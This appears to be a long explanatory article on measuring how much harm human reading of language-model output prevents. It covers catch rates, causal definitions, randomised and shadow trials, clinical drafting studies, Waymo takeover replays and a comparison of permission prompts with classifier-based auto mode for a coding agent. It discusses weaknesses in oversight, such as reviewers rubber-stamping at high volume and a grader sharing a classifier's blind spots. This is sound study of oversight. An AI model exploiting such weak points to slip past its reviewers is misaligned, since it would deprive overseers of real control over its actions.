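# How to estimate the protection that human reading of model output provides

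## What human reading can prevent, and how protection is defined

People read much of what language models write before it has any effect. A patient reads a chatbot's suggestion about a dose before taking the pill. A nurse edits a drafted reply before sending it, and a programmer looks at a command before letting a coding agent (a model that takes actions through tools) run it. Human reading means that a person sees the output before it takes effect and can reject, correct, question or ignore it. When a product built this way has few accidents, we can't tell from the accident count whether the model seldom makes dangerous mistakes, people catch them, or both.

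Suppose model A produces 2 dangerous outputs in every 1,000 and its readers catch half of them, while model B produces 10 in every 1,000 and its readers catch 90%.

| | Dangerous outputs per 1,000 | Catch rate | Harms with readers | Harms without readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 90% | 1 | 10 |

Both products record 1 harm per 1,000 outputs. If people stop reading the outputs and nothing else changes, model B causes five times as much harm as model A. Nobody notices this difference while people still read the outputs, but it matters a good deal to a company that wants to send outputs straight to a database.

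Statisticians call this an identification problem. If *b* is the base rate (how often the model produces dangerous output in ordinary use) and *c* is the catch rate (the share of dangerous outputs that readers stop or correct), the observed harm rate is *b*(1 − *c*), which is one equation with two unknowns. The harm rate is 1 per 1,000 if the model produces 1 dangerous output per 1,000 and readers catch none, but also if it produces 100 per 1,000 and readers catch 99%. A million more sessions of the same kind would measure the harm rate more precisely but leave *b* and *c* as uncertain as before. A study has to observe something else, such as the model's output with nobody reading, or the readers' performance on dangerous output planted by a researcher.

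Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument along these lines in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their best example is a phishing email with a link to click before a deadline. Thousands of honest emails contain the same kind of request, and the malicious part is on the linked web page, which is never shown to the model. Whether the text is dangerous depends on where it is used, so they conclude that most safety questions make no sense without a specified context. They write mainly about misuse. They exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, and say that studying models does make sense for those harms. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts several of their points but objects to the blanket claim, because some safety measures do belong at the level of the model and others at later stages.

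The two-model example relies on only a modest part of their thesis. Model A is safer than model B in one respect, because its output would do less harm if nobody read it first. We can call this the model's own safety. Even this base rate of harm depends on the tasks as well as the model. A model that gives 2 dangerous answers per 1,000 cooking questions may well give 20 per 1,000 when it administers servers. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use (road layout, speed limits and weather, for a self-driving car), while work on frontier models typically looks at factors beyond any one application.

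### What a reader does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, by correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, or retraining or redesigning the system. Most people using a chat window aren't overseeing the system this deliberately, but they still prevent harm.

Human readers can prevent harm from model output in three ways. They can reject or correct the output. They can also steer the model through what they tell it. If someone asks about a painkiller and then mentions taking warfarin, that changes what the model will write next, and the dangerous answer may never appear. Finally, readers decide whether to act on the output, so someone who finds a piece of bad advice odd can ignore it.

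Steering and silent disbelief both distort the logs. When steering succeeds, the log contains no dangerous output, so the model looks safer than it would be if no one read its output. When a reader silently disbelieves a dangerous output, the log contains that output but no correction, so she seems to have missed it. A researcher who estimates *b* and *c* from ordinary transcripts may therefore get both wrong.

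It also matters whether the process can take effect without the human. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human who acts as a gate, without whom the process produces no effective decision, from one who acts as a switch, able to stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The paper places the division between two adjacent levels on an older scale of automation. At the first level, the computer executes a suggestion only if the human approves it. At the next, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and executes it if there is no veto. This is a single step on a scale of increasing machine authority, but it changes the kind of causal role the human has.

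"Without the reader" has an obvious meaning for a switch, because the process already has a default course, but not for a gate. A permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one action by an agent before it runs, is a gate. If the person were simply removed, the agent would wait forever and harm nobody. People who ask about removing review mean that something else would take the person's place: a rule that approves every action, a rule that denies every action on a list, or a classifier that judges each action. The amount of harm differs greatly between these replacements, so anyone estimating what readers prevent has to name the replacement. In the two-model example, every output takes effect as written when there is no reader.

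Some readers are unable or unwilling to stop harmful output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, drawn from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A patient who checks a dosage usually has the power to refuse it but lacks the knowledge to see that it is wrong. Someone who uses a model to write phishing emails has both the power and the knowledge to stop them, but reads every word and sends them anyway because he intends the harm. Any catch rate therefore describes particular people with particular aims, and an average over all of a product's users may describe none of them well.

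### Harm that runs through the reader

So far the reader has appeared only as a barrier to harm, but some harms happen because someone reads the output. Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot whether he can wait until Monday. The model writes a calm, plausible paragraph about strained muscles, and he stays at home because it reassured him. Persuasion and phishing emails also do their harm by being read. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to an individual, though the AI Snake Oil essay gives no figure for how many recipients such emails would deceive.

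Readers can also spoil good output. A tired reviewer might change a correct dose to a wrong one, or block a command that would have closed a security hole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* counts the risks from human intervention among those that good oversight should reduce.

Some experimental evidence comes from a related setting in which the reviewer is a model. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna review randomly chosen tool calls by weaker agents. They conclude that review may improve or harm performance depending on the action, though their evidence for gains is stronger than their evidence for losses. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing the calls that build a timestamp raised the task score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). For a rarely used tool that converts seconds into a time, the intervals ran from substantial losses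 to substantial gains, so harm from review is possible but not demonstrated. A language model's mistakes as a reviewer may also differ from a person's.

Protection can be positive for one harm and negative for another in the same product. People who read a coding agent's commands may prevent most file deletions but also absorb bad security advice from its explanations. Adding these effects into a single estimate would hide both.

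If a harm exists only in the reader's mind or in what the reader then does, removing the reader brings it to zero by definition. The calculated protection is then the whole harm with a minus sign, which is correct but uninformative. For such harms, it is better to compare kinds of reading, such as reading with and without a warning, or to compare the model with whatever the person would have consulted instead.

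### The definition

Let *M* be the model, let *R* be 1 if a person reads the output before it takes effect and 0 if not, and let *Y* be the harm that follows. Protection is

P(M) = E[Y | do(M, R=0)] − E[Y | do(M, R=1)].

E is the expected value, here the average over the tasks in question. The *do* marks an intervention, meaning that someone chooses the model and whether a person reads the output, as an experimenter would, instead of observing which outputs happened to get a reader. Protection can also be defined with potential outcomes. Each output has two, the harm that would follow if a person read it and the harm that would follow if nobody did, and protection is the average difference between them. Only one of the two can be observed for any given output, so researchers must estimate the other, called the counterfactual, from other outputs.

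For model A protection is 2 − 1 = 1 harm per 1,000 outputs, and for model B it is 10 − 1 = 9. The relative version divides by the harm without reading:

P(M) / E[Y | do(M, R=0)].

Relative protection is 50% for A and 90% for B, and it is undefined for a model that would cause no harm unread. Absolute protection is the number of additional accidents to expect if people stop reading the output. Relative protection is more useful for estimating the effect of a new model. If the base rate falls from 10 to 5 and readers still catch 90%, absolute protection drops from 9 to 4.5 while relative protection stays at 90%. However, a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, in which case readers would catch a smaller share of them.

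What goes into *Y* is a choice. A reader who blocks everything achieves perfect protection against dangerous output and makes the product worthless. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, handle the corresponding problem for judges who decide on bail. Their measure of a decision-maker's error is

R(ℓ) = (share of false negatives) + ℓ × (share of false positives).

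(This R is a risk, not the *R* for reading.) A false negative is an arrestee whom the judge releases without cash bail and who then misbehaves. A false positive is one who must post cash bail but would have behaved without it. The weight ℓ is how bad a false positive is, with a false negative counted as 1.

For model output, a false negative is a dangerous output that gets through, and a false positive is a safe one that the reader blocks. Suppose the readers of both models also block 30 safe outputs per 1,000, and each such block is a tenth as bad as a harm, so that together they are equivalent to 3 harms. The net benefit of reading is then 9 − 3 = 6 for model B and 1 − 3 = −2 for model A. A company could reasonably keep the readers for model B and drop them for model A, although both products have the same accident rate.

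### The product form and what it assumes

For quick estimates there is a shorter formula:

protection = base rate × catch rate × severity,

where severity is the average harm that a dangerous output does when it takes effect. With severity set to 1 it reproduces the figures for A and B. It is attractive because researchers can measure the factors in separate studies and multiply them. It also fails easily.

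One assumption of the product form is that readers catch grave and trivial errors equally often. Suppose that of model B's 10 dangerous outputs, 9 do 1 unit of damage each and the tenth does 100, and that readers catch the nine small ones but miss the large one. Their catch rate is 90% and the average severity is 10.9, so the product form gives 10 × 0.9 × 10.9 = 98.1 units of damage prevented, when the readers prevented only 9 of 109. The correct expression weights each catch by the harm it averts, and it equals the product form only when catching and severity are uncorrelated. There is no particular reason to expect that, because grave errors may be conspicuous, or may be grave exactly because they look normal.

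The formula also assumes that readers leave safe outputs unchanged. If they instead make one safe output in 1,000 harmful through a bad correction, this adds almost exactly 1 harm per 1,000 outputs for model A, which has 998 safe outputs per 1,000. Protection then falls from 1 to about 0.002 for model A, and from 9 to about 8 for model B. A fixed rate of bad corrections removes the largest share of the protection for the safest models, because they produce the fewest harmful outputs for readers to catch and the most safe ones that readers could make harmful.

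The product form also assumes that a caught output does no harm, which isn't true if the correction fixes only half the problem. A missed output must do the same harm it would have done unread, which isn't true if a colleague trusts the result because somebody signed it off. Finally, the base rate must be the same with and without reading, which isn't true when users steer the model. If a base rate comes from chat logs in which users supplied missing facts as they went along, it is too low for an unattended system, and that makes the product form wrong too.

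### Removing the reader with everything else fixed, and letting everyone adapt

"What would happen without the readers?" can mean two things. A fixed comparison removes the person but keeps the model, requests and safeguards the same. An adaptive comparison also includes how users, developers and the model itself would respond to the person's absence. In causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with effects running through intermediate steps, the fixed comparison would give a direct effect and the adaptive one a total effect.

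Suppose model B produces 1,000 outputs a day, and its owner dismisses the people who read them. On the first day nothing else changes, and harm rises from 1 to 10. After a few months, the developer has added an automatic filter that stops 8 of every 10 dangerous outputs, and the users, who no longer spend time reading outputs, send four times as much work.

| | Outputs a day | Dangerous per 1,000 | Stopped per 1,000 | Harms per 1,000 | Harms a day |
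|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in place | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Readers gone, all else fixed | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Readers gone, everyone adapts | 4,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The readers' protection per 1,000 outputs is 9 under fixed removal and 1 under adaptive removal. Per day, it is 9 and 7. Adaptation can also make the adaptive figure higher than the fixed one. If the developer adds no filter and users become confident and hand over riskier jobs that double the base rate, harm rises to 20 per 1,000 outputs and the adaptive figure is 19.

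The definition of P(M) describes fixed removal, which is the right measure for comparing the models' own safety or stating what readers contribute today. A company that wants to forecast next year's accidents needs the adaptive figure, which depends on decisions nobody has made yet. It is a mistake to measure one and report it as the other, for example by citing a product's good record after it dropped review and added a new filter as proof that its readers had prevented little.

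The model can adapt too, though more slowly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that, besides preventing harm and authorising actions, people in the loop provide interactions that developers can use to train the model further. Without those people, developers lose their corrections, so the model's safety a few versions later may partly depend on whether people kept reading its output.

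The quality of a reader's review can also change while they are still employed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, one that degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. If that is right, *R* = 1 covers both a fresh reviewer with ten messages and a tired one with a thousand, and a study should state which of them its protection figure applies to.

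For agents, a definition of protection also has to specify how much review is removed at once. Reviewing one step may change which steps the agent takes next, and so how many later reviews there are. Sawarni and colleagues therefore separate three effects: the effect of one review when later steps are still reviewed at random, the effect of one review when no later step is reviewed, and the effect of a whole policy (such as reviewing every order cancellation) compared with never reviewing. They warn that the effects of single reviews do not in general add up to the effect of the policy. For example, if two successive permission prompts would each stop the same deletion, the files are lost only when both prompts are removed. A researcher who tested the prompts one at a time would report that neither gives any protection.

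Fixed removal includes this kind of reaction. The model and the starting task stay the same, but the course of the session can change. Fixed removal excludes slower changes in people's habits, the surrounding safeguards and the model's training.

### Confounding, selection and randomisation

Comparing harm from output that people read with harm from output that nobody read gives a biased estimate of protection, because people choose what to read.

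Suppose a firm's staff read 1,000 high-stakes outputs, of which 20 are dangerous, and release 1,000 routine ones unread, of which 2 are dangerous. The staff catch half of the dangerous outputs they read, so 10 harms follow from the read outputs and 2 from the unread ones. Comparing the groups makes reading seem to add 8 harms per 1,000 outputs, although it prevented 10. The stakes are a confounder because they affect both whether anyone reads an output and how much harm follows. Statistical adjustment for the stakes would normally help, but it can't here because the firm has no unread high-stakes outputs to compare with the read ones. Adjustment needs every kind of case to have some chance of falling into either group, a requirement that Ben-Michael and colleagues list as overlap.

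Selection determines which cases reach the data. When a reader denies a command, it never runs, and nobody learns whether it would have done damage. Accident reports have the opposite gap because they include only accidents the reader failed to prevent, so an analyst who used only those reports would estimate a catch rate of zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues face the same difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, in studying court decisions. When a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the arrestee would have done if released without it.

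Randomisation deals with confounding by letting chance decide which outputs get a reader. High-stakes outputs then make up about the same share of both groups, and factors the researcher didn't record also tend to balance. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report an example from the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm was not a language model but a risk score based on age and criminal history. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation on bail, and if it was odd they didn't. The prosecutors who brought the charges could not manipulate the number. The advice had little overall effect. In the 1,891 first-arrest cases of the preliminary data, the judge asked for no cash in 705 of 943 cases without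 the printout and in 705 of 948 with it.

The Wisconsin trial, however, randomised the advice and kept the judge in every case, so it tests whether an algorithm improves a human's decisions. Estimating protection requires comparing the algorithm's decisions with and without the human, and the trial has no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues partly address this by calculating the best and worst that the algorithm could have done. Where the score favoured release without cash bail and the judge agreed, the outcome is on record. Where the judge set bail instead, they allow for either outcome, so the range widens with the number of such disagreements. On interim data they find that the score alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. This is some evidence that a human can prevent an algorithm's errors, but the judge also had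 a police affidavit and sometimes heard from the lawyers, and so was doing much more than reading the score.

An experiment on human reading would assign the reader at random, and two of the conditions that Ben-Michael and colleagues set for their own design also apply to it. One is single-blinding, which means the arrestee must not know whether the judge saw the score, so that the score can affect the arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision. Likewise, the model's input should be identical in both groups. If only one group's prompt mentions that a person will check the work, the experiment measures the effect of that sentence along with the effect of the person's reading.

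They also assume that treating one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. This is hard to satisfy with human readers, because a reviewer looks harder after catching a bad command and hardly looks at all after approving two hundred good ones. An experimenter can reduce this problem by assigning each reader or each week, rather than each output, to a condition, but will then need many more outputs to reach the same precision.

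## Comparing reviewed and unreviewed output from the same model

Researchers can estimate protection directly by randomly assigning only some of a model's outputs to human readers, scoring the same draft before and after a person edits it, or comparing sessions in which users happened to review the output with sessions in which they didn't. Random assignment needs the fewest assumptions, but most available results come from the other two methods.

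### Assigning review at random

For example, a clinic might use a model to draft replies to patients and have nurses read every draft before sending it. A researcher first fixes the model version, its instructions and the kinds of message the study covers. Software then randomly assigns each draft either to be read by a nurse or to be sent as written. It should make this assignment only after the model has written the draft, so that the assignment can't influence what the model writes.

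No clinic should send patients unread drafts just to see how many patients come to harm. In the shadow variant, the researcher withholds the drafts in the no-review group, and those patients get a reply that a nurse has checked. Scorers then judge how much harm the withheld drafts would have done. They have to judge the reviewed replies in the same way, even if the clinic knows what happened after those replies went out. Patients sometimes ignore bad advice, so judged harm can be much higher than actual harm. Comparing judged harm in one group with recorded harm in the other would credit the nurses with preventing harm that patients would have avoided by themselves.

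The scorers need the patient's record and a fixed scale for the severity and likelihood of harm, and they shouldn't know which group a reply belongs to. Concealing the group is hard because one abrupt human sentence among three smooth paragraphs reveals the editing. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which scorers were asked to guess each document's group. If scorers guess much better than chance, their ratings may partly reflect their opinion of AI. When a nurse discards a draft and writes her own reply, the scorers rate her reply, because that is what the patient receives.

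When the researcher compares average harm in the two groups, each draft stays in its randomly assigned group, even if a nurse approved it without opening it. Nurses probably skip the drafts that look easy, so moving those drafts to the unread group would make unread output look safer than it is.

A researcher may want to leave only a few high-stakes outputs unread, which is fine if the analysis accounts for the different reading rates. The firm in the earlier example has 1,000 high-stakes outputs, 20 of them dangerous, and 1,000 routine ones, 2 of them dangerous. Its staff catch half of the dangerous outputs they read. If the firm randomly assigns 90% of the high-stakes outputs and 10% of the routine ones to a reader, the read group has 9.1 expected harms per 1,000 outputs and the unread group has 3.8. Reading therefore seems to add 5.3 harms per 1,000 outputs, despite the randomisation.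 Comparing read and unread outputs within each category corrects this. Reading prevents 10 harms per 1,000 high-stakes outputs and 1 per 1,000 routine ones, which averages to 5.5 because the firm has equal numbers of each.

Dangerous outputs are rare, so these studies have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of outputs needed in each group is roughly

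n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ is the harm rate without readers and p₁ the rate with them. Model B from the earlier example, with 10 harms per 1,000 outputs unread and 1 per 1,000 read, needs about 1,060 outputs per group. Model A, with 2 and 1, needs about 23,500. The safer the model, the more it costs to find out whether its readers are doing anything.

The experiment can also change how carefully people read. Suppose the nurses normally read 200 drafts a day each and catch 60% of the dangerous ones. The trial takes away half the drafts, and with only 100 to read, they catch 90%. If the model produces 10 dangerous drafts per 1,000, the trial's estimate of protection is 9 per 1,000, but in ordinary practice the nurses prevent 6. The data would not reveal the error, because the unread drafts are the same however well the nurses read. Nurses who know that researchers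 are checking their work may also read more closely than usual, which would inflate the estimate too.

The researcher can keep the workload constant by filling the gaps in each nurse's queue with drafts from outside the study. She can also compare the nurses' approval rates and reading times during the trial with those from the months before. If both have changed, the trial has measured a level of vigilance that will disappear when it ends.

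The shadow variant has a further problem with agents, because a command changes files that the agent will read before choosing its next command. If the researcher withholds the command, she can't see how the session would have continued. She has to run the unreviewed session in a copy of the user's environment, with stand-ins for outside services, and score what happens there.

### Scoring the same draft before and after editing

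Only one version of a reply reaches the patient, but scorers can judge the harm in both the model's draft and the final version the person produced from it. Protection is then the average drop in judged harm from draft to final version, so no separate group of unread outputs is needed. If readers never make a safe output harmful, this pairing also reduces the number of outputs needed to detect the difference for model A from 47,000 in two random groups to about 8,000.

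*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that made part of this comparison. In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston answered messages from invented cancer patients. GPT-4 generated the 100 scenarios and an oncologist corrected them. The doctors first wrote their own replies, then edited drafts by GPT-4 without knowing who or what had written them. Each doctor edited 26 drafts and answered a survey about each one, including how much harm it could do. The study has 156 assessments of 100 drafts because 56 drafts went to two doctors each.

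The doctors saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one more (0.6%), for a total of 12 (7.7%). The abstract of the 2023 preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, mistakenly gives "11/156 (7.7%)" for severe harm or death, but the preprint's results section has the same counts as the published paper. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the patient's problem was.

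The 7.7% is closer to an estimate of GPT-4's base rate of harm on these scenarios than to the harm that the oncologists prevented. Estimating their protection also requires knowing how much harm remained after editing. Chen and colleagues had two other physicians classify what the edited replies contained, such as advice to seek urgent care, but nobody scored those replies for harm.

The evidence on what the editing achieved is mixed. The doctors made larger changes to the drafts they considered more harmful, so they acted on what they noticed. But the edited replies stayed close to the drafts. They averaged 160 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 34 for the replies the doctors wrote alone, and a statistical test found no difference between drafts and edited replies in the overall mix of content (p = 0.81). The test can't show whether the doctors removed the dangerous sentences, because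 removing a single sentence, even one that would have killed the patient, could leave the mix almost unchanged.

The doctors who edited the drafts also judged the harm, so the count omits any error they failed to notice. Suppose 20 drafts are dangerous and the editors notice and repair 12 of them. The editors would report 12 dangerous drafts before editing and none after, a catch rate of 100%. Independent scorers who found all the errors would report 20 before and 8 after, a catch rate of 60%. Physicians did miss errors in a simulation that Medical Economics reported on in 2025, where all but one "sent" at least one AI-drafted reply containing an error. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2024 pilot, has the same weakness. Physicians who used an AI scribe rated the errors in 356 of the scribe's 7,545 draft notes by the harm they could do if left uncorrected.

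Independent scorers also miss errors, but two of them working separately can estimate how many. Suppose the first scorer finds 12 dangerous drafts and the second finds 10, of which 8 are also on the first scorer's list. The second scorer found two thirds of the first one's drafts, so she probably found about two thirds of all the dangerous drafts, which would make the total 15. Together they found 14, so by this estimate they missed one. This calculation, which ecologists use to estimate fish populations, assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Subtle errors tend to escape both scorers, so the true total is probably higher.

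Omissions may be especially hard to find. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, points out that the reader has to recognise that something is absent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A scorer who hadn't thought of that question might consider the draft's advice harmless.

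A complete before-and-after comparison exists for an older technology, speech recognition. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined a sample of 217 notes that doctors had dictated at two American health organisations. Software turned the recordings into text, professional transcriptionists corrected it, and the doctors reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and compared all three versions of the note with it.

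| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists and doctors together reduced clinically significant errors by 96%. The doctors' final review removed about half of those that the transcriptionists had left. These are net figures, so they already account for any errors that people introduced. Finding errors was hard even with a reference transcript. In a subset of 33 notes, two annotators marked a total of 329 errors but agreed on only 171, although most of the errors they disagreed on were small differences in ordinary words.

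These percentages probably don't carry over to language models, because the transcriptionist could listen to the recording. A patient who reads a chatbot's advice about a dose has nothing comparable to check it against.

Two recent studies scored language-model output before and after human editing. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system that used Gemini 2.0 Flash. The system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then wrote a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and a message to the patient. Experienced primary care doctors edited these texts and decided whether to send the message. Other doctors, who had the correct answer for each scenario, rated the original and edited versions.

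Editing by the overseeing doctors improved the system's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. When junior doctors had done the interviews and written the notes, editing improved the diagnosis in 12 of the 60. Vedadi and colleagues found that editing did not significantly improve the system's diagnoses or treatment plans, although the overseeing doctors consistently corrected details that the system had made up.

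This is evidence against assuming that expert review improves good drafts, but it doesn't show that review gives no protection. The raters scored quality, and many edits only shortened the system's long notes, such as by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. A rater could score such an edit lower even if it made the patient no less safe. The overseeing doctors also declined to send the message in 4 of the 60 scenarios and asked for a follow-up consultation instead. If any of those messages was dangerous, refusing to send it was the most valuable thing the reviewer did, but a comparison of edited and unedited text doesn't count it.

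In the Kyoto trial, editing did help. Eight doctors used a model from the same family, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, to draft discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented eye patients. Takayama and colleagues kept the unedited drafts as a separate group, and eye specialists scored all the documents on six criteria, including possible harm, without knowing their origin. The unedited drafts scored lower in quality than both the edited versions and the documents that nine other doctors wrote without the model. However, the trial randomised which doctors received drafts, and every draft in the main comparison had a doctor to edit it, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of editing. The evidence on editing is also weaker than 48 unedited summaries and 48 unedited letters would normally provide. The model ran at a setting that removes most randomness, so its eight drafts of each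 document for each patient were probably almost identical, and only one specialist scored each case.

Serious errors may be too rare for studies of this size to estimate how often reviewers catch them. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), auditors checked 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. The resulting catch rate of 83% is based on a single error, and all six physicians might miss the next one.

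Larger studies tend to measure how much people edit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients from 2023 to 2025, in which edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) and message length are common measures. The Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and tested how much editing drafts from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and other models would need. The amount of editing is useful for estimating workload, but it is a poor measure of protection because some edits don't correct errors. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), the edits to notes from 200 encounters include corrected facts, but also added specialist detail and reorganised paragraphs.

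Light editing is also ambiguous. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), physicians revising hospital summaries changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. The paper interprets the difference as a sign that the model's summaries were better, which may be true, but physicians who trusted the model too much would produce the same numbers.

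### Replaying events from the moment a person intervened

Researchers can sometimes find out what a stopped action would have done by recreating the situation at the moment someone intervened and letting the system continue by itself. Waymo did this for its self-driving cars. During testing, a trained operator sat behind the wheel and took over when something looked dangerous. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used data from 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019 to simulate what would have happened if the operators had not taken over.

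The simulation started from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data and ran the same version of the driving software the car had used that day. A newer version would have been misleading, because Waymo had used these same takeovers to improve it. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved. Without this step, a following driver who had no reason to brake in the real event would hit the simulated car.

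More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact in the simulation, so an analyst who counted every takeover as a prevented collision would have overstated the operators' contribution more than a thousandfold. The remaining 27 takeovers would have ended in a contact had the operator done nothing. Another 19 contacts really happened with an operator on board, ranging from a pedestrian walking into a stationary car to a crash that set off airbags. On these figures, the operators prevented 27 of 46 contacts (59%), or about 4.4 per million miles.

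These results depend on Waymo's own models of other people's behaviour. In one event, a car was travelling the wrong way in the Waymo's lane late at night. Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was impaired or exhausted and would not have reacted, so in the simulation the car hits the stationary Waymo at 29 miles per hour. If they had assumed an alert driver, the simulation might have shown no collision.

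The same method would work for coding agents such as Claude Code, whose users reject about 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an isolated copy, a researcher could restore the files to their state just before a rejection, approve the command and let the same model version continue. Because the model's behavior varies from run to run, she would repeat this perhaps 20 times per rejection and record how often serious damage followed. She would also have to decide whether later prompts still reach a person, since a user who approved one bad command might well have stopped the next.

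Waymo had to simulate only a few seconds after each takeover, but an agent's session can go on for hours and involve colleagues, customers and outside services, and the researcher would have to simulate them all. The replay also keeps everything the user said before the rejection. If she had already warned the agent about the production database, the replayed agent has that warning too, so the study measures only what the final rejection prevented.

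### Comparing sessions from ordinary use

Companies have records of many sessions in which a person reviewed the model's actions and many in which nobody did. Comparing them costs much less than running an experiment. Anthropic compared two modes of its product Claude Code, using sessions from May and June 2026. In manual mode, a person approves actions at permission prompts. In auto mode, a separate check by a classifier blocks actions it classifies as too dangerous.

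Anthropic started with sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, where 7 stands for damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged manual sessions, 6.3% included harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

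Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions its pipeline flagged in each mode or what share of all sessions they made up. A difference in that share between modes could explain the whole gap. Suppose 63 of every 100,000 sessions are harmful in each mode, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of the flagged sessions are harmful. If it flags 2,625 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, 2.4% are harmful.

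The calculation can also be run backwards, from the flagged sessions to the rate of harmful sessions among all sessions, which is *q* × *f* / *s*. Here *q* is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, *f* is the share of all sessions that the pipeline flags, and *s* is the share of harmful sessions that it flags. The table keeps the published percentages and is based on the assumptions that the pipeline flags 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and that *s* is 1 in both modes.

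| Auto-mode sessions flagged per 100,000 | Harmful auto-mode sessions per 100,000 | Harmful manual sessions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 63 |
| 2,625 | 63 | 63 |
| 5,000 | 120 | 63 |

All three rows fit the published figures, but auto mode is safer in the first and more dangerous in the last. There is reason to suspect that the flag rates differ. Anthropic says auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, and a longer session has more actions that could trigger a flag. Nobody outside the company can tell how large the difference is.

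Anyone could calculate *f* from the total number of sessions in each mode, which is the missing denominator, and the number flagged. Estimating *s* would require grading a large random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode in the same way. If graders found no serious harm in 10,000 unflagged sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. In the example, there could then be up to about 30 harmful manual sessions in addition to the 63. Because sessions differ in length, the rates should also be given per 1,000 actions.

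Even with complete counts, the comparison would be biased because users chose their mode. When Anthropic published these figures and announced that auto mode would become the default, it still recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If users were already doing this in May and June, the manual sessions included more of the work in which a mistake destroys production data, and manual approval would look worse for that reason alone. Anthropic's separate experiment with 1,053 testers avoids this problem by showing the same commands to the people and the classifier. Comparing the same user on similar tasks in both modes would remove part of the bias, though people may still switch to manual when a job makes them nervous.

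The grading could also favour auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and an AI classifier decided which actions could run in auto mode. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of harm, the grader is most likely to miss the actions that the classifier wrongly allowed. Human experts could check for this by grading a random subset of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

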